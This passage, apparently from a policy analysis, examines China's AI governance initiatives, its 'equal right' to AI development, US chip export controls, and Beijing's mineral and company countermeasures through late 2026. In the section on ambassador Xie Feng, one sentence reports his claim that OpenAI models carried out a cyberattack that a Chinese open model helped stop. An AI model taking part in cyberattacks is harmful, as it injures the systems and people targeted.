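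China mainly needs the controls lifted, because its companies have the money to buy advanced chips and the engineers to use them. Zambia, which co-hosted a UN meeting on AI with China in 2024, has a much greater need to be supplied with chips. By invoking "equal rights", Beijing can present its own grievance as one that the whole developing world shares. Yet lifting the controls on China would do little for Zambia and could make chips scarcer there, since Chinese companies would also be bidding for them.

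### Could a country withhold chips on safety grounds?

China also proposes in the initiative that countries test AI according to its level of risk and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It wants them to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and asks major powers in particular to be prudent about military uses. These proposals raise the question of whether a chip-exporting country may refuse to sell to a foreign buyer that it believes will train a dangerous model without proper testing.

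The initiative contains no direct answer. Refusing a terrorist group would plainly be acceptable, because the equal right belongs to countries. Refusing a country that had failed a test also seems acceptable if an international body ran the test and applied it to everyone, since the rules would be equal and the refusal would not be unilateral. The difficulty comes when one government decides alone that another can't be trusted, which is how the American controls work. The word "maliciously" in the Chinese text might allow a refusal in good faith, but the two governments would be unlikely to agree on whether the exporter was acting in good faith.

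China accepts conditions of this kind in nuclear trade. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but most must accept international inspections. China also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate export controls, and has resisted admitting India because India has not signed the treaty. So China does not object in principle to a group of suppliers withholding a dangerous technology.

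AI has no such treaty and no inspectors. China supports UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. Until one exists, the initiative's main weakness as a guide to chip exports is that an exporter with a genuine safety concern has no agreed way to act on it.

That weakness does not make the American rules safety rules. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on how powerful it is and where the buyer is based, not on how carefully the buyer tests its models, so a cautious Chinese laboratory needs the same licence as a reckless one.

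### How the wording changed

The first text that Beijing asked other countries to adopt left out its strongest language. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure they need for AI. It calls for "equal opportunities" rather than equal rights, and for respect for intellectual property. It also calls for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so no one is obliged to sell. The resolution does not mention monopolies or coercive measures. The closest it comes is calling for fair competition in the AI market and a "non-discriminatory business environment". It also excludes military AI, which is Washington's main reason for the controls.

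More than 140 countries sponsored the non-binding resolution, and the United States supported it. The milder wording probably made US support easier. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their "positive role" and then criticised a proposed US Treasury rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. Washington had evidently not read the phrase as criticism of its own policy.

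A year later Beijing published a milder text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, aims to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow openly. "Non-sensitive" is a concession, because it implies that countries may hold some technology back. The plan doesn't say who decides what is sensitive, so an American official could accept the sentence and reply that an H100 is sensitive. The plan also drops the earlier text's references to an equal right to develop AI, monopolies and coercive measures. Two months later, in the ministry's *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), Beijing asked only that countries keep supply chains "stable".

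Chinese diplomats repeated the accusation in speeches. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the 2024 UN meeting that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony" (translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*). In September 2025 his deputy, Ma Zhaoxu, warned the UN against AI as "an instrument of hegemony". He also claimed that every country has a "right to AI development" and should have an equal part in decisions (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The phrase "right to AI development" recalls the "right to development" that the General Assembly declared in 1986, with only the United States voting against.

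In 2026 "monopoly" returned, but mainly in headlines. On 5 June, Mao Ning said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", which an editor changed to "monopoly" in the headline of Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The same month, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), from China's State Council Information Office, brought back "equal rights" in AI governance. It complained of a few countries' "monopolization of international affairs", not of technology.

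Xi told the World AI Conference on 17 July that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026) both used "monopolise" in their headlines. Neither the Chinese nor the English text of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) contains that word, "equal rights" or "coercive measures". Xi did keep the complaint about "overstretching the national security concept", placing it in his paragraph on AI safety, right after calling for laws, monitoring and human control. In his view, then, security is a good reason to regulate AI, but it does not justify one country putting its own security above another's.

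Other officials were blunter. The day before Xi spoke, Lin Jian opposed "drawing ideological lines and imposing technological blockades", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). Lin took the phrase about ideological lines from the 2023 initiative, but spoke of "blockades" where the initiative had referred to monopolies and coercive measures.

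The Chinese news site TMTPost reported that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, warned American business leaders on 17 June against another "iron curtain", and that by 23 September he had written of a "silicon curtain" in the *People's Daily*. Winston Churchill had popularised "iron curtain" to describe Soviet control of eastern Europe, so Xie was turning a Western accusation around. He used the phrase "iron curtain" again a week later in a *Newsweek* interview, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). He argued there that openness does not make AI less safe, saying that in July the American company Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to stop a cyberattack by OpenAI models. The incident shows that open models can help defenders, but not that they are safe in everyone's hands, and it has little bearing on who should be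 able to buy chips.

### A principle, a bid for support or a case against the controls

Some see the equal right as a principled claim on behalf of poorer countries. The South Centre (2024), a Geneva-based research organisation of developing countries, said the UN resolution aims for AI that is "ethical, equitable, and beneficial to all". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai warns of "algorithmic dependency and digital colonialism".

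On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa among the members. China has offered little practical help so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is fewer than eight a year for each country if about 130 share them equally. He also offered cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no chips.

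George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thinks Xi is seeking developing countries' support. He told Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, that Xi was presenting China as a reliable partner for them, and he called WAICO an answer to Pax Silica, the American framework for working with allies and partners on AI supply chains. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, leaves open whether WAICO will produce "genuine pluralism" or its members will simply adopt Chinese standards.

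The bid has had mixed results. India and the Philippines signed up to Pax Silica and are not on the WAICO list, nor is any G7 country. But three WAICO founders, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, are among the five countries for which Washington introduced chip licences in November 2026. They now have their own grievance about American chip controls.

Others see mainly an argument against the controls. Global Times took this view in 2023, and Stanciuc called Xi's 2026 speech a critique of American policy as well as a pitch to developing countries. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, contrasted the speech's call for openness with export controls and corporate blacklists. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese institute that contrasts an open path led by China with an American one built on export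 controls. The 2023 paragraph on equality supports this reading, since its last two sentences describe the chip controls without naming them.

The later texts fit a bid for support better than a campaign against the chip controls or a stand on principle. Beijing dropped the language on monopolies and coercive measures from the UN resolution, where it may have had to, but also from two later texts that were largely its own. If it had mainly wanted to fight the chip controls, it would have had good reason to keep that language. If it had been acting purely on principle, it would probably have offered poorer countries more computing power, though China is short of advanced chips itself. A bid for support can still benefit developing countries if China offers something they want.

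## Beijing's countermeasures and whether they fit its principles

Beijing built its own export controls while its diplomats argued against barriers to AI. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of minerals that makers of chips and weapons need, taken action against American chip companies and threatened firms that follow certain US rules. Beijing has described only a few of these measures as retaliation for the chip controls. Commentators often describe them all that way, inferring the link in the other cases mostly from the timing.

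| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Official reason | Who linked it to the chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | Micron chips barred from critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity Law | security flaws in the products | observers |
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Export Control Law | national security | observers |
| 20 Oct 2023 | Licences for graphite | Export Control Law | national security | observers |
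| 3 Dec 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Export Control Law | national security, non-proliferation | MOFCOM, indirectly |
| 3 Dec 2024 | Industry associations' warning about US chips | none | unreliable supply | the associations |
| 9 Dec 2024 | Antitrust case against Nvidia | Anti-Monopoly Law | broken merger conditions | observers |
| 4 Apr 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Export Control Law | national security | few; most linked it to US tariffs |
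| 21 May 2025 | Threat over US guidance on Huawei chips | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | discriminatory US measures | MOFCOM |
| 9 Oct 2025 | Rare earth rules for goods made abroad | Export Control Law | military use abroad | observers |

Article 48 of the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets China take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm it. Beijing could therefore retaliate openly, but in its notices on mineral export controls it usually cites the law in general terms and gives national security as the reason, much as Washington does in its own notices.

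### Minerals

China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, used in radar and fast-charging electronics, and more than half of its germanium, used in infrared lenses and fibre-optic cable. MOFCOM announced that exports of both metals would need licences three days after the Dutch government published a licence rule for chipmaking machines. The Foreign Ministry said the controls were not aimed at any country. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told *China Daily* that they were "just a start" and that China would go further if others tightened their technology restrictions. Exports of both metals fell to zero in August 2023, the first month of licensing, and then partly recovered. Chinese customs recorded no direct shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so the December 2024 ban largely formalised an existing halt.

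The graphite controls are less clearly linked to the US chip rules. MOFCOM announced the licence requirements three days after the second US chip rule, but graphite is mainly a battery material, and the ministry dropped older temporary controls on five less sensitive kinds of graphite at the same time. South Korean battery makers received their first approvals within weeks.

The ban of December 2024 came a day after the third US rule and named the United States. That day, a MOFCOM spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and politicising trade, which comes close to calling the ban retaliation. Under the notice, anyone "from any country or region" who passed the minerals on to American buyers could be held liable, WorldECR reported. China had since September required export licences for antimony, which is used to harden bullets and make plastics flame-resistant. The price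 of antimony trioxide in Rotterdam had more than tripled in 2024 before the ban began.

Some Chinese antimony still reached the United States despite Beijing's export ban. US customs data show that 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides arrived from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good deal of it was probably Chinese. Beijing faced the same problem of resale through third countries that Washington has with Nvidia chips.

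Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It introduced the April 2025 export licence requirement two days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and on the same day as its own tariffs, so the requirement was probably a response to the trade war rather than the chip rules. It had the largest measured effect of any Chinese export control. Exports of rare earth magnets in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, the European price of dysprosium, a rare earth, tripled within weeks, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets.

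Even so, these licences gave Beijing bargaining power over chips. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to speed up rare earth exports.

### Companies and compliance

In May 2023 Beijing's cyberspace regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It said Micron's products posed serious security risks but didn't publish its evidence. Micron estimated that about half its sales to customers based in China were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

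China's market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In December 2024, a week after the third chip rule, the regulator announced an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken such conditions. In September 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding against the company but didn't say what it had done wrong. If the complaint is that Nvidia withheld chips, the company may have broken Chinese conditions by obeying American law.

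Four industry associations, representing chipmakers, carmakers, telecoms companies and internet companies, were much more direct. On 3 December 2024 they blamed the new US rule for making American chips unreliable. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Communist Party controls all such associations. The semiconductor association said Chinese industries "will have to exercise caution when purchasing U.S. chips". The telecoms association asked the government to investigate the security of supply chains for critical infrastructure, and the internet association asked companies to take "proactive countermeasures". The associations still recommended chips that foreign companies make in China. Their warning had little visible effect on AI chip sales. Nvidia sold $4.6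 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before Washington stopped the sales.

Beijing's clearest official response to a chip measure was MOFCOM's threat of 21 May 2025 over the US guidance of 13 May against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington had softened the guidance to a warning about the risks of using the chips, but MOFCOM said it was still just as discriminatory. The ministry said that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Article 12 of that law forbids organisations and individuals to implement discriminatory foreign restrictions on Chinese companies, and allows the victims to sue.

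A foreign bank with a data centre in Shanghai could then face a penalty in the United States for using Ascend chips and a lawsuit in China for refusing them on American advice. Beijing does not seem to have publicly punished anyone for such a refusal. A company can also avoid the problem by giving a commercial reason for its choice, which would be hard to disprove.

### The October 2025 rules and the double standard

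Beijing's own version of long-arm jurisdiction came on 9 October 2025. MOFCOM's Notice 61 would have required foreign companies to obtain its permission before moving certain goods between two countries outside China. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes this as China's first use of two American techniques:

- A "de minimis" rule covers a foreign product because of the controlled material inside it. China's threshold was 0.1% of the product's value, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. A part worth $10,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10 of the listed rare earths. The usual American threshold is 25%, or $2,500, although it is zero for some advanced chipmaking equipment.
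- A "foreign direct product" rule covers goods made abroad with the controlling country's technology, even if they contain none of its materials. The United States uses one to stop foreign factories from making advanced chips for China.

The notice also singled out chips and AI. MOFCOM would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with at least 256 layers, or for developing AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* calls these descriptions "almost identical" to American ones. China's memory threshold was looser, however, since the 2022 US rule covered flash memory from 128 layers. MOFCOM would generally have refused foreign military users, listed companies, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company. Mayer Brown (2025), an American law firm, points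 out that the 50% test copied a US rule on affiliates issued ten days earlier.

That same week, MOFCOM condemned new American additions to the Entity List as "long-arm jurisdiction". Trump accused China of trying to hold the world "captive" through its position in magnets, and threatened an extra 100% tariff. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that day. Trump's complaint closely resembled China's own objection, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, to using monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. China's licensing requirement for materials used in every advanced chip factory could cause that kind of disruption.

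Beijing replied that its controls were lawful, did not target any country and served to protect its security. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) gives their purpose as safeguarding "national security and national interests". In answers translated in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*, the ministry said that controlling goods with both civilian and military uses was "an internationally common practice". It later said that its controls were not bans, that it would approve civilian applications that met the rules, and that its control list had about 900 items, against more than 3,000 on the American one. It also said that Washington was the one applying a double standard.

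Beijing's defence that its controls are lawful shows only that they follow Chinese law, just as the chip rules follow American law. China's controls would be harder to defend under world trade rules. In 2014 China lost a WTO case over rare earth export limits, which it had defended as a way to conserve a natural resource. To defend the 2025 rules, it would probably have to rely on the security exception, which China accuses Washington of overstretching in the case it brought against the chip controls.

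Beijing can more easily defend the October rules as non-discriminatory than the 2024 ban. The October rules applied to every country, although the clause on advanced chips would have fallen mainly on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where companies make them. Beijing can defend the 2024 ban, which named one country, as retaliation, but retaliation is by nature discriminatory. The October rules are harder to defend as retaliation because they would have burdened countries that had done nothing to China. International law allows a state to break an obligation in response to another state's wrongful act, but only towards that state and in proportion to the injury. Beijing can therefore rarely defend the same measure as both non-discriminatory and a countermeasure.

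Beijing's security reason for its rare earth controls is as plausible as Washington's for its chip controls. Missiles and fighter jets use rare earth magnets, so China has good reason not to supply them to a rival's armed forces. But accepting this reason means accepting that a country may control civilian goods beyond its borders because some of them have military uses. Beijing can then object to how far the US chip rules go, but not to long-arm controls as such.

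There is still a reasonable case for using a weapon that you want everyone to give up. Washington used these techniques first and on a larger scale, and Beijing may have had no other way to make Washington bargain. Events partly support this. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Beijing suspended the new rules for a year and Washington suspended its affiliates rule. The provisions on foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December, never took effect. But Beijing can bring the rules back, and the main American chip controls stayed in force.

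### When Beijing turned down the chips

From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay under the 2023 limits. Washington changed its mind in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States was selling China only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

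Beijing's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to ask whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia said the chip had no backdoor. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, which gave the suspicion some basis but were not evidence about the H20 itself. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October, roughly 1% of sales in the quarter to April.

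The pattern repeated with the much stronger H200. Trump cleared it for sale in December 2025, this time in return for a 25% payment, collected as a tariff when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to China (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the route. Washington approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held back most imports. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

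Beijing then let in somewhat more of the licensed chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of the total revenue it had forecast, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who put the number of chips waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. That is three times Kessler's upper estimate of how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2025. At $25,000 each, Nvidia's reported sales over the two quarters would cover only about 130,000 chips, so the figure may be too high, or most of the chips may have been unsold.

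Beijing's refusals weaken its complaint that Washington denies it technology, at least for these two chips. China cannot easily blame Washington for a shortage of H200s when its own officials kept them out. The refusals are also hard to reconcile with Mao Ning's 2022 argument that "the choices of businesses" should shape supply chains, since Chinese businesses wanted the chips. The complaint still holds for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which Washington and its allies do not let China buy.

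Beijing has a stronger case when it complains about dependence. Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, so a Chinese company that built its data centres around American chips could lose its supplier at any time. Lutnick had said openly that dependence was the aim. Beijing also had a commercial reason to refuse American chips, because every H200 sold in China takes a sale from Huawei. Both motives lead to the same policy, so the import figures can't show which one is behind it.

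The revenue shares gave Beijing another argument. If a chip would strengthen China's army, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer to export. American officials could answer that they had already judged the older chips an acceptable risk and were only charging for permission to sell them. Even so, selling licences makes it harder to present the controls as purely a matter of security.

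### The truce as of early December 2026

The Busan truce has lasted through short extensions. At the Trump-Xi summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to extend it by two months, although American officials complained that rare earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of the October 2025 rare earth rules to 10 January 2027.

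On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its mineral ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027. The suspension applies to the second clause of the 2024 notice, which covers gallium, germanium, antimony, very hard industrial materials and the stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the first clause, a ban on sales to the American military, remains in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM think tank, told the newspaper that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

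The truce has not stopped Beijing from retaliating over other disputes. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on drone exports to the United States, put six American entities on its countermeasure list and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. MOFCOM said it was responding to US restrictions on Chinese telecoms and other equipment and to sanctions over Xinjiang, not to the chip rules. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the steps "overall restrained".

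Beijing does not appear to have carried out its 17 November threat over the remote-access rule. Its most visible step since then, the mineral extension a week later, was conciliatory. The threat was conditional, and existing large-scale providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. Both Chinese suspensions expire before that date. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the talks fail, Beijing can retaliate simply by letting the suspensions lapse.
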